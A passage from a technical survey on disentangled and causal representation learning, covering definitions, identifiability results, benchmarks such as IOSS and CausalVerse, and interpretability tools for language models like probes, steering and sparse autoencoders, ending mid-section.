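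Reddy and colleagues partially confounded dSprites by selecting images so that, for example, squares were always small and hearts always large. The effects varied by model. With one code per factor, unconfoundedness fell from 0.90 to 0.33 for β-TCVAE but only from 0.90 to 0.86 for FactorVAE, and the counterfactual generativeness of DIP-VAE rose from 0.04 to 0.10. Even on the full dSprites set, where the factors are independent, assigning two codes to each factor instead of one lowered β-TCVAE's unconfoundedness from 0.90 to 0.60.

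### Factors that cause one another

Many scenes do not fit Suter and colleagues' definition. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) uses a scene with a lamp, a pendulum and a shadow. The shadow depends on the pendulum, so the two cannot both be factors in a disentangled causal process. But all three are separate things, and someone may well want a code for each.

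Causal representation learning is meant for such cases. Komanduri and colleagues give it three goals:

1. Recover the causal variables from the observations.
2. Recover the graph of which variables directly affect which.
3. Recover the mechanisms, meaning the distribution of each variable given its direct causes.

(Here "causal variable" can mean either a factor or its code. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* notes that researchers in this field seldom use separate words for the two.)

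Recovering the variables exactly is usually too much to ask, because the data do not reveal, for example, whether a code should measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* states the usual standard:

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j))

Z* stands for the true variables, π for a reordering, and each ψⱼ for an invertible function of a single variable. Each code must therefore contain one whole variable and nothing else. Komanduri and colleagues call a learned model disentangled if it meets this standard. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses the word the same way for variables with a limited number of values. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) also defines a weaker version that lets variables mix within a group. In this version, a group of codes must be an invertible function of a group of variables, with no leakage from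 other variables or from noise.

A correct graph does not guarantee separate codes. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that the data can determine the whole graph while some codes may still mix a variable with certain of its direct causes. In the lamp scene, a model could correctly identify that the lamp affects the shadow, but its code for the shadow could still change with the lamp's position when the shadow's length stays the same.

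### Independent mechanisms instead of independent variables

Under a causal definition, a representation can be disentangled even when its codes stand for variables that affect each other, because the mechanisms behind those variables are separate. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the principle of independent causal mechanisms. They mean that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others.

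They illustrate it by comparing weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different proportions of high stations, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both. With invented numbers:

| | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| P(high) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| P(cold given high) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(cold given low) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(cold) | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| P(high given cold) | 0.53 | 0.82 |

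One can describe the stations in the causal direction, by the distribution of altitudes and the chance of cold at each altitude. Only the distribution of altitudes then differs between the countries. One can also describe them in reverse, by the distribution of temperatures and the chance that a cold station is at high altitude, but then both parts differ. Schölkopf and colleagues call the causal description the disentangled factorisation and all other factorisations entangled. Altitude and temperature are still strongly correlated in both countries.

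Modularity also still holds, provided that changing one factor means holding the others fixed. Marconato and colleagues imagine a piece of metal whose colour depends on its temperature, and a representation that stores the temperature twice, in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, and the colour once. Heating the metal changes all three codes, because it also changes the colour. Changing the colour directly affects only the colour code. If someone sets both factors, each code depends only on its own factor. A person who knows that heat changes the metal's colour would distrust a "temperature" code that never affected the colour code.

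The mechanisms make it possible to work out what would have happened if a variable had been different. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* gives the example Y := 3X + U, where U is noise. If X was 2 and Y was 6.5, then U must have been 0.5, so if X had been 1, Y would have been 3.5. Neither the codes for X and Y alone nor the graph, which shows only that X affects Y, would give this answer.

Codes can also stand for the noise terms instead of the variables. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes an encoder that recovers the independent noises and a decoder that first computes the causal variables from them and then the image. For the weather stations, the codes would be the altitude A and the part U of the temperature that altitude does not explain. These codes are independent, as the older methods were designed to make them. But U is not a code for temperature, because U changes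 when a station is moved uphill and heated to keep its temperature constant. So when the causal variables affect each other, making the codes independent is a different goal from giving each variable its own code.

### Testing the word "narrower"

Researchers describe the relation between causal and ordinary disentanglement in opposite ways. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* treats the causal requirements as stronger than those of ordinary disentanglement. On its research page *causal representation learning*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems instead calls disentanglement with independent factors a special case of causal representation learning. Komanduri and colleagues agree, since independent factors have a causal graph without arrows.

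Both descriptions are right, but about different things. Causal representation learning covers more kinds of data-generating process, because it allows factors to affect each other. For any one process it demands more of the representation, because it asks for the graph and the mechanisms as well as the variables. "Narrower" is accurate only in the second sense, and only in comparison with modularity. Four cases show how the definitions overlap:

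| Case | Independent codes | Modular | Suter and colleagues | Causal representation learning | Easy to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour with two printers, one code each | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it allows hidden confounders | Yes |
| Independent size and brightness, codes rotated by 45 degrees | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Temperature and colour of metal, one code each | No | Yes | No | Yes, with the right graph and mechanisms | Yes |
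| Hidden biological causes of ripeness, one code each | Depends on the causes | Yes | Only if they do not affect each other | Yes, with the right graph and mechanisms | No |

**Correlated but causally separate factors.** The encoder that outputs s and c has correlated codes, but each code depends only on its own factor, and painting an object does not change its shape. Suter and colleagues designed their definition for this situation. The situation fits less easily into causal representation learning, whose standard formulation assumes independent noise and hence no hidden confounders. Counting the printer as one of the variables would satisfy that assumption, but then no encoder could recover all the variables, because shape and colour do not always identify the printer.

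Two codes can be independent but rotated, so that enlarging or brightening a ball changes both. Holding one factor fixed doesn't stop either code from changing with the other factor, so the representation fails the test of Suter and colleagues. It also fails the standard in causal representation learning, which allows reordering and rescaling but not mixing.

Factors that are easy to name can still affect each other, as the temperature of a piece of metal affects its colour. Separate codes for these two factors are modular, and anyone can understand them. With the right causal arrow and mechanisms, they also meet the goals of causal representation learning. The definition of Suter and colleagues excludes them, however good the encoder is, because one factor affects the other.

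A representation could have a code for each real cause and still be unreadable to almost everyone. Marconato and colleagues point out that most people don't understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe. "Redness" is easy to understand, but in their view it isn't one of the causes of the apple's appearance. Even a familiar factor can be hard to recognise if its code shuffles the values, for example by giving 10, 11 and 12 degrees the codes 7, −40 and 3. Such a code passes the causal definitions because it depends on only one factor and loses no information. Marconato and colleagues therefore also require, for interpretability, that the code rise or fall steadily with its factor.

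### Which definitions contain which

A representation that satisfies either causal definition is also modular relative to the same list of factors. If neither the photographs nor the encoder involve randomness, a code with a perfect IRS depends on only one factor, as modularity requires. Zhang and Sugiyama already define modularity by what happens when someone changes colour and holds shape fixed, so the do(.) notation adds little to the modularity requirement. Suter and colleagues add the condition that the factors do not affect each other. Causal representation learning adds the requirements that the codes lose no information about the variables and that the graph and mechanisms are correct.

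Neither containment holds in reverse. Separate codes for the metal's temperature and colour are modular but do not satisfy Suter and colleagues' definition. An encoder with a constant output is modular but recovers no variables.

Neither statistical independence nor the definition of Suter and colleagues implies the other. The encoder for the two printers satisfies their definition without having independent codes, and the rotated encoder has independent codes but doesn't satisfy the definition. If the factors have no confounders, an encoder with exactly one code per factor does have independent codes, but the rotated encoder still shows that independent codes need not separate the factors.

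All of these comparisons assume that we know the real process, and the verdict on an encoder can change with the process even if every photograph stays the same. Suppose a second workshop has only one printer. It chooses a cube or a ball with equal probability. Then, with probability 0.82, it uses the usual colour for that shape, which is red for cubes and blue for balls, and otherwise the other colour. It produces red cubes 41 per cent of the time and red balls 9 per cent of the time, exactly like the workshop with two printers. But here shape affects colour, and forcing the next object to be a cube gives it an 82 per cent chance of being red:

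| | Two printers | One printer |
|---|---|---|
| P(red given cube) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| P(red given do(cube)) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Factors that do not affect each other | Shape; colour | Shape; whether the colour is the usual one |
| Disentangled encoder, according to Suter and colleagues | s and c | s and s × c |

The encoder that outputs s and c could still be acceptable in causal representation learning for the workshop with one printer, as long as it came with a causal arrow from shape to colour, but that arrow would be wrong for the workshop with two printers.

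## Causal disentanglement when the true process is unknown

A causal claim about a representation involves three tasks. Someone has to state the property, a network has to learn a representation that has it, and someone has to check whether the network succeeded. Stating it is the easiest. Wang and Jordan write the requirement of Suter and colleagues, that the codes stand for factors that do not affect one another, as

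P(Zⱼ | do(other codes = z)) = P(Zⱼ)

for every code Zⱼ and all values z. In words, setting the other codes from outside does not change the distribution of this one. Nobody needs to know how the data arose to write this down. But the left-hand side describes the outcome of an experiment, and most data sets record only what happened without one.

### Two workshops, one set of photographs

A single printer that picks the colour first can match the output of the two printers exactly, just as the one that picked the shape first could. It picks red or blue with equal probability, then makes a cube with probability 0.82 if the colour is red and 0.18 if it is blue, so P(cube given red) is 0.82 in both workshops. But if each owner loads only red plastic, which is the intervention do(red), the share of cubes rises to 82 per cent with the colour-first printer and stays at 50 per cent with the two printers.

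We could tell which workshop we are in by printing a hundred objects after the change, since one workshop would produce about 50 cubes and the other about 82. We could not tell from any number of ordinary photographs, because anything calculated from how often shapes and colours occur together has the same value in both workshops. This includes the correlation of 0.64, the total correlation of 0.32 bits and the mutual information gap. The interventional robustness score of Suter and colleagues is also the same in both when evaluators estimate it from labelled photographs. That estimate assumes that the factors do not affect each other, which is the point in dispute.

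Yet the two workshops again need different encoders, one with codes s and c for the two printers and one with codes c and s × c when colour comes first.

### What the possible combinations reveal

Wang and Jordan found a partial way out, which is to ask which combinations of values occur and ignore how often. Suppose that the factors do not affect each other but share a confounder with possible values k. Once we know k, the factors are independent, so

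P(shape, colour) = Σₖ P(k) × P(shape | k) × P(colour | k)

Wang and Jordan also assume positivity, which means that any value of a factor that occurs at all can occur with every value of the confounder. If a shape and a colour each occur, positivity makes all the probabilities on the right greater than zero. Their sum is then also greater than zero, so that combination of shape and colour must occur. The support is therefore a complete grid. For continuous factors with limited ranges, it is a filled rectangle, or a box if there are more than two factors.

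The two printers satisfy positivity because each makes both shapes in both colours. A workshop in which one printer made only red cubes and the other only blue balls would violate it, leaving two corners of the grid empty even though neither factor affects the other. In Wang and Jordan's example of skin colour and skin texture, positivity fails if the common cause includes detailed genetic information, which rules out some skin colours, but it can hold if the common cause is coarser and only makes some values more likely.

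When positivity holds, a combination of code values that never occurs in the data is evidence of entanglement. For example, if no photograph shows a rabbit in the sea, then "the animal is a rabbit" and "the background is the sea" cannot both be codes of a disentangled representation.

The independence-of-support score (IOSS) turns this into a measurement that needs no labels:

1. Rescale every code so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
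2. Form the box of all combinations of these values.
3. Find the point in the box that lies farthest from any combination that actually occurs. Its distance from the nearest one is the score.

A score of 0 means every combination occurs. For continuous codes, the program scatters random points over the box and measures how far each is from the nearest data point. The result depends on the numbers of images, codes and random points, so comparisons are fair only when these are equal. Even good codes do not quite reach 0 in a finite sample. In an illustration with three features of simple shapes, the true features scored 0.13 when uncorrelated and 0.14 when highly correlated, while mixtures of them scored 0.27.

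Both workshops produce all four kinds of object, so any encoder gets the same score in both:

| Codes | IOSS in either workshop | Disentangled with two printers | Disentangled when colour comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and c | 0 | Yes | No |
| c and s × c | 0 | No | Yes |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.5 | No | No |

The score correctly rules out the rotation. After rescaling, each rotated code takes the values 0, ½ and 1, but only four of the nine combinations occur, and some of the missing ones are ½ away from the nearest combination that does. The score cannot distinguish between the other two encoders. Under these assumptions, a complete grid is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. Wang and Jordan say that their theorem holds in only one direction, although the introduction to their 2022 preprint had still referred to the "sufficiency" of the score under suitable conditions.

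The gap is large, because one can often transform entangled factors until every combination occurs. Replacing people's foot length with its percentile among people of the same height does this. The condition is more useful when only linear mixing remains possible. Suppose one factor ranges from 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 2, and an encoder outputs their sum and their difference. If the sum is 4, both factors must be 2 and the difference must be 0, but if the sum is 2, the difference can be anything from 0 to 2. Some combinations of sum and difference therefore never occur, even though each value is within its own range. Wang and Jordan cite a theorem by Ahuja and colleagues (2023) that generalizes this. If another argument has already determined the factors up to a linear mixture, and every pair of codes fills the rectangle formed by their ranges, then the codes are the factors themselves,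 apart from order, scale and zero point. The method does not apply to factors without limits, such as those that follow bell curves, because their ranges have no edges to inspect.

To test the score, Wang and Jordan selected images from four data sets so that the true features had correlations above 0.8. They treated these features as the disentangled codes and made entangled ones by adding a random cubic polynomial of all the features to each. They then counted how often a measure rated the disentangled codes as better:

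| Measure | MPI3D | SmallNORB | dSprites | Cars3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOSS | 99.8% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 89.2% |
| Total correlation | 85.8% | 7.0% | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| Wasserstein dependency | 95.6% | 47.8% | 31.0% | 96.4% |

Wasserstein dependency is another measure of how far codes are from being independent. On three data sets, total correlation scored far below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, because it penalises good codes for the correlations between the factors. However, the test suits IOSS because it uses polynomials, which distort the box, and includes no mixtures like c and s × c, which leave the box full.

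Wang and Jordan also used the score as a penalty when training a VAE on images with correlated features. They knew the true features of these images, which they needed to compute the interventional robustness score of the resulting codes. The codes had a higher robustness score than those of an ordinary VAE, β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, and a stronger penalty raised it further without worsening the model's fit to the images.

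### Guessing the confounder

Someone who knows the subject may be able to say what the confounder is. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *C-Disentanglement*, build such guesses into the definition. They choose a set of labels C, and replace the true effect of an intervention by an estimate that adjusts for these labels:

P(Zᵢ | doᶜ(other codes = z)) = Σ P(Zᵢ | other codes = z, C = c) × P(C = c)

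The sum is over the values c of the labels. A representation has the property relative to C if this estimate equals P(Zᵢ). With no labels, the condition reduces to ordinary statistical independence. If the labels include every confounder and no label is an effect of the factors, the estimate equals the real effect of the intervention.

In the workshop with two printers, the quality of the guess matters a great deal. The true probability of a cube under do(red) is 0.50:

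| Label for each photograph | Estimated P(cube given do(red)) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| The printer, correct four times in five | 0.77 |
| The printer, always correct | 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues argue that partial information still helps by relaxing the independence requirement. Here it helps only slightly, since a label that is right 80 per cent of the time removes a sixth of the error.

A perfectly accurate label can also mislead if it plays a different causal role. Suppose that the printer in the other workshop picks a colour and then one of two programs. It runs program 1 for 90 per cent of red objects and 10 per cent of blue ones. Program 1 makes a cube with probability 0.9 and program 2 with probability 0.1. Red objects are then cubes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, as before. The programs have the same statistical relation to shape and colour as the two printers,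 so adjusting for the program also gives 0.50. But loading red plastic would produce 82 per cent cubes, because the label, here the program, is an effect of colour instead of a cause. Complete records of label, shape and colour would be the same in both workshops, so choosing the right calculation requires knowing how each workshop makes its objects.

Liu and colleagues apply the idea in a model called cdVAE. It gives each value of the label its own bell-shaped prior, with its own centre, instead of pulling all codes towards a single prior. The codes can then correlate across the whole data set while remaining independent within each group. The rotation problem remains, because the bell curves within a group have equal widths. Rotating all the codes therefore leaves them independent within each group, whether or not the guess about the confounder was right.

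On CANDLE, a set of images of computer-generated objects in front of photographed scenes, cdVAE scored 0.35 on unconfoundedness and 0.54 on counterfactual generativeness. Six other methods scored at most 0.20 and 0.32. The researchers had introduced correlations into these images themselves. On photographs of celebrities, they used the presence of eyeglasses as the label, and cdVAE had an IOSS of 0.21, which was lower, and therefore better, than the best competitor's 0.34. Eyeglasses are an odd choice of confounder, since they hardly cause other facial features, and age is more plausibly a cause of wearing them. The lower IOSS is also weak evidence of causal disentanglement, because mixed codes can have a low IOSS too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the choice of labels, which must have a limited number of distinct values.

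### What further data can add

**Several environments.** Suppose the owner of the two printers starts using printer A for only 20 per cent of objects. The share of red objects falls to 26 per cent, and the probability that a red object is a cube falls from 0.82 to 0.65. If the workshop that picks colour first ran short of red plastic, the probability that a red object is a cube would stay at 0.82. That workshop would have to change both its share of red and its rule for choosing shapes to match the new photographs. Someone who assumes that few mechanisms change at once would therefore conclude that the photographs came from two printers. This conclusion requires both that assumption and photographs from more than one environment.

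Paired photographs show an object before and after a change, and how useful they are depends on how the change came about. Suppose someone photographs a red cube and then an otherwise identical blue one. The encoder with codes c and s × c changes both codes, while the one with codes s and c changes only c. Training that assumes each pair differs in one factor can therefore select s and c, in either workshop. Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs of this kind.

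Rerunning the process with another colour and all its other random choices unchanged produces a different kind of pair. In the workshop with two printers, a red cube becomes a blue cube. In the workshop that picks colour first, it becomes a blue ball, because the printer again chooses the usual shape for the colour. These pairs would distinguish the workshops, but producing them requires control over the process.

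**Actions, interventions and time.** Some theorems state exactly what such data can determine. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) study images with a record of which action or intervention took place, but not of what it affected, as well as videos without such a record. In their main example, the factors are the horizontal positions of a tree, a robot and a ball, and a remote control drives the robot.

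The idea is to choose, among the models that fit the data, the one with the fewest causal arrows. If the codes are the robot's position and the tree's position, the remote control needs an arrow only to the robot's. If the codes are the sum and difference of those positions, driving the robot changes both, so the remote control needs two arrows. Choosing the model with fewer arrows therefore rules out this mixture.

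The theorems rest on four main assumptions:

- Apart from some noise, the image determines the factors, and the map between them is smooth in both directions.
- Given the past and the recorded actions, the factors at any one moment are independent. In particular, no factor affects another instantly.
- The actions, or the past factors, influence the present ones strongly enough and in sufficiently varied ways.
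- The learned model reproduces the distribution of the data exactly and has no more arrows than the real process.

If they hold, the data determine the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, except for some mixing that depends on the arrows. For actions the rule is simple. A code for one factor may also contain a second factor only if every action that affects the first also affects the second. For videos, a similar rule applies to the influences from one moment to the next:

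| Data | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| One action, which affects only the robot | The robot gets its own code, but the other two codes may mix all three positions |
| One action for each object | All three positions get their own codes |
| Three actions, each of which affects a different pair of objects | All three positions get their own codes |
| Video in which the tree affects the robot and the ball, and the robot affects the ball | All three positions get their own codes |
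| The same, but the ball also affects the robot, which follows it | The tree gets its own code, but the robot and the ball may stay mixed |

Lachapelle and colleagues call the results in the first and last rows partial disentanglement. New actions could remove the mixing that the theorem does not rule out, but more data of the same kind would not.

The workshops show how restrictive the second assumption is. Shape and colour are correlated within each object, whichever workshop made it, so neither process qualifies if the photographs are the only record. Recording the printer would restore independence in the first workshop, but the printer affects both factors, and by the rule above they may stay mixed. If the owner also recorded days with unusual plastic, which affects colour alone, the colour code would have to be free of shape, while the shape code could still contain colour. (The theorems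 concern continuous factors, so this carries over the rule and not the proof.)

Choosing the model with the fewest arrows can also give the wrong factors. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a process in which every factor may depend on the past of all the others, with Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction. A suitable rotation gives a second model of the same images in which each factor depends only on its own past. If the first model is true, choosing the one with fewer arrows between factors gives the wrong answer. The third assumption excludes this case because the influence in it is too uniform, but that assumption is hard to verify before the hidden factors have been found.

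**Hidden confounders.** *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems* (Li, Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) compares earlier results that allow other kinds of process but assume the causal graph is known. Many of these results require a separate intervention on every factor. Others require 2n + 1 different distributions for n factors, so three factors require seven distributions.

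Li and colleagues go further and allow hidden confounders between the factors, with data from any combination of environments and interventions. Their example is recordings of brain activity from epilepsy patients in several countries. Sleep affects how well a drug works, the drug affects seizures, and socioeconomic status influences both sleep and treatment. A researcher who wants to generate realistic recordings for different drugs needs a code for the drug that isn't mixed with sleep, but may not mind if it is mixed with something else. The method determines which factors can be separated from which others, but it still needs the graph, including the places where hidden confounders act. The two workshops differ in their graphs, so someone who cannot tell them apart could not supply the right one.

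### The same answer twice, or the right one

When nobody knows the true factors, researchers often retrain a network and see whether the same codes return. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give separate names to the two things that such a test might seem to show. Let f and f′ be the encoders from any two training runs that reach the best possible score, and let u(x) be the true factors behind an image x. Up to an error ε and a simple transformation h, such as a rotation or a reordering,

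- a representation is statistically identifiable if f(x) ≈ h(f′(x)), so that the runs agree with each other
- it is structurally identifiable if h(f(x)) ≈ u(x), so that every run agrees with the truth.

Agreement between runs requires much less. Nelson and colleagues prove that if training fixes a network's output, as it does when a network reconstructs images perfectly, the codes inside it are nearly the same in every run, up to rotation, reflection and shift. How closely they match depends on how much the decoder stretches or shrinks distances. The theorem assumes almost nothing about where the data came from. A second theorem shows that linear independent component analysis (ICA) can remove most of the remaining rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the codes undetermined.

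The real process must also meet several conditions for the network to match it. Its factors must be independent and must not follow bell curves, and it must nearly preserve distances when it turns them into images. Moving a white square across a black background nearly preserves distances, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Enlarging the square is less suitable, because the same increase changes more pixels when the square is already large. Shape and colour are not independent in either workshop, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network would find them.

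The experiments support both parts of the theory, within limits. For two separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M, the average mismatch between their internal representations was 22 per cent of the overall spread when the researchers could only reorder codes and flip their signs. The best rotation reduced the mismatch to 15 per cent. ICA, which does not compare the two models, achieved a quarter of that reduction. For two copies of an image classifier, ICA achieved 40 per cent of the best rotation's reduction.

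Applying ICA to the codes of a plain autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained only to reconstruct the input) raised the average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65 on four image data sets with known factors. The best of three specialised methods reached 0.59. The researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings, so these scores reflect what the method can achieve when those factors are known.

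The last test used microscope images of cells, for which nobody has a list of true factors. The aim was to separate the effects of altering a gene from differences between experimental batches. A classifier had to recognise altered cells on plates that were not in its training data. For the gene MTOR, its score was 0.663 with the original codes, 0.690 after standardising them and 0.705 after ICA, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random rotation instead of ICA gave 0.679. The improvement with ICA is consistent with a better separation of biology from batch effects, but it does not show that individual codes match biological causes.

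### Why the benchmarks are simulations

Checking whether a method has recovered the real factors requires knowing what they are. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that no collection of real photographs or videos comes with a complete set of causal variables and their graph. Researchers have therefore tested methods on either very simple artificial scenes or practical tasks with real data. A method may perform well on a practical task because it has captured real causes or because it has captured correlations that happen to help, and the result alone does not show which.

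CausalVerse is an attempt to make the artificial scenes more realistic. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 scenes, including people in rooms, physics experiments, robots and traffic. Each scene has between 3 and more than 100 causal variables, all of them recorded. Users can change the process, for example by adding environments, so that it meets or violates a theorem's assumptions.

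Chen and colleagues first tested four methods on images of three physical processes: a ball rolling up a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring and light bending as it enters another material. They compared them with a network that learned from the true factor values. MCC is the average correlation between matched factors and codes, and R² measures how well a program can recover the factors from all the codes together:

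| Method | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The first row shows that the images contain the necessary information and that a network can extract it. Three of the other methods also kept most of this information but mixed the factors across codes. This is expected for Contrastive Learning and Multiview, whose theory guarantees only that the factors can be recovered as a group. Sufficient Change is designed to produce separate codes but needs many environments, and these data had only four. Mechanism Sparsity, which relies on the same principle as the theorems of Lachapelle and colleagues, needs a process with few arrows, which the scenes were not guaranteed to have.

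Results on video were worse. Five methods designed for sequences had an MCC between 0.17 and 0.25 on falling objects and between 0.19 and 0.25 on a robot scene.

When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments for Sufficient Change, the method's MCC rose clearly, so part of its poor performance came from unmet assumptions. A method that relies on environment labels can also fail badly when they are wrong. In a separate test on pictures of people, Chen and colleagues attached the wrong environment labels to the images, and the method's R² dropped to −6.8, far worse than always guessing each factor's average value. The network trained on the true factors was much less affected.

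Simulations also have limits. Chen and colleagues designed the causal graphs by hand, and the images lack natural noise such as differences between cameras. A method that recovers every factor of the simulated spring may not do the same for real photographs if the process that produced them doesn't meet the conditions known to hold in the simulation, and the photographs alone may not be enough to tell whether it does.

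## Features inside trained language models

A language model computes internal numbers called activations, each from earlier numbers by known equations. Anyone with a copy of the model can change an activation, let the computation continue and see what comes out. Researchers can therefore test claims about what causes what inside the model, even if they know nothing about the causes behind its training text and cannot rerun the process that produced it.

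### Causes in the world and causes in the model

Suppose a small language model is trained only on a list of what the two printers made, with entries such as "red cube" and "blue ball". After the word "red", a well-trained model gives "cube" a probability of 0.82, because 82% of the red objects in the list are cubes. If researchers find the activations that represent colour and switch them from red to blue, that probability should fall to 0.18. Colour is therefore a cause of the predicted shape inside the model, even though painting an object in the workshop doesn't change its shape.

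The printer that picks the colour first would produce a list with the same frequencies, so training on that list would give the same model. In that workshop, loading blue plastic would lead to fewer cubes. No experiment on the model can show which workshop the list came from. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) makes the same distinction between interventions on the process that generates the data and interventions on a model's internal representation.

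### Probes, steering and superposition

Researchers who study language models usually call factors "concepts" and call the codes they extract "features". Many assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis holds for some concepts but not all. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists exceptions such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models.

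A linear probe tests whether a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Researchers label many texts, record the model's activations for each one, and train a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label. The result can depend heavily on the choice of concept. In a model that had learned to continue games of Othello, Lee and colleagues report that probes for telling black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent.

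A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have memorised the right label for each word. To control for memorisation, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the score of a second probe, trained on labels assigned to words at random.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. Researchers add the direction to the activations, or set a feature to a chosen value, and then run the rest of the model's computation. For example, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge.

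Single activations are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. For example, three concepts can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which can be removed by setting negative values to zero. If the first two are present with strength 1, each measures only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

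A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations:

z = σ(Wh + b)  ĥ = Dz + b′

Each column of the matrix D is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative feature values to zero and is trained with a penalty on the total size of the rest, whereas a Top-K autoencoder keeps only the k largest values. Neither needs labels, so the problem of missing combinations returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, good reconstruction does not reliably separate two features that always occur together.

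### Causally separable concepts

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives these ideas a causal definition. It treats a concept as a hidden variable through which the context influences the next word. Pairs of words that differ only in that variable, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", specify the concept.

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Language (English or French) and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't switch to both languages at once. Although the name includes the word "causally", the condition resembles the earlier requirement that red balls and blue cubes both be possible.

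The model in this theory predicts the next word y after a text x by

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the model's final vector for the text and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the word. A concept has a linear representation among the words if all its pairs differ in the same direction, so that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". Park and colleagues prove that this direction also works as a probe. Unlike a trained probe, it does not absorb accidental correlations. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French might partly measure gender, but the difference between "roi" and "king" would not.

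One might expect separable concepts to have directions at right angles, but training does not determine the angles. If someone multiplies every word vector by an invertible matrix and every text vector by the transpose of its inverse, all the predictions stay the same while the angles change. Park and colleagues therefore choose a different way to measure angles, the causal inner product, which they define as any inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept tells us nothing about its value for a separable concept. This leads to the formula

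⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

A four-word vocabulary might have the vectors king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), so they are 45 degrees apart in ordinary geometry. The inverse of the covariance matrix has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The new inner product uses this matrix, and its value for the two directions is 4 − 4 = 0, so they are orthogonal, as intended.

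The formula measures statistical dependence among words, and the assumption about random words gives it a causal interpretation. Suppose that "king" and "reine" each made up 41 per cent of the vocabulary and the other two words 9 per cent each, like the objects from the two printers. The formula would then put the same two directions about 130 degrees apart, although all four combinations still exist. Park and colleagues specify that the assumption is about words drawn from the vocabulary, not from ordinary text, where separable concepts may well be correlated. Even with the assumption, the inner product is not unique, and they pick a convenient one.

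They found supporting evidence in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. However, orthogonality alone is weak evidence, because even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the website LessWrong, objects that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, respond to this problem by examining the exceptions. They compared the directions for all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three models. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly nearly orthogonal, and the remaining overlaps matched real similarities between languages. Steering along these directions changed word probabilities but gave only limited control over the models' text.

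The theory also covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, and only concepts with suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept without such pairs. Within these limits, the theory describes what *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) calls an ideal setting, in which steering one concept does not change the concepts separable from it.

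### An experiment with four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how far real features fall short of this ideal. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, with labels for four concepts:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

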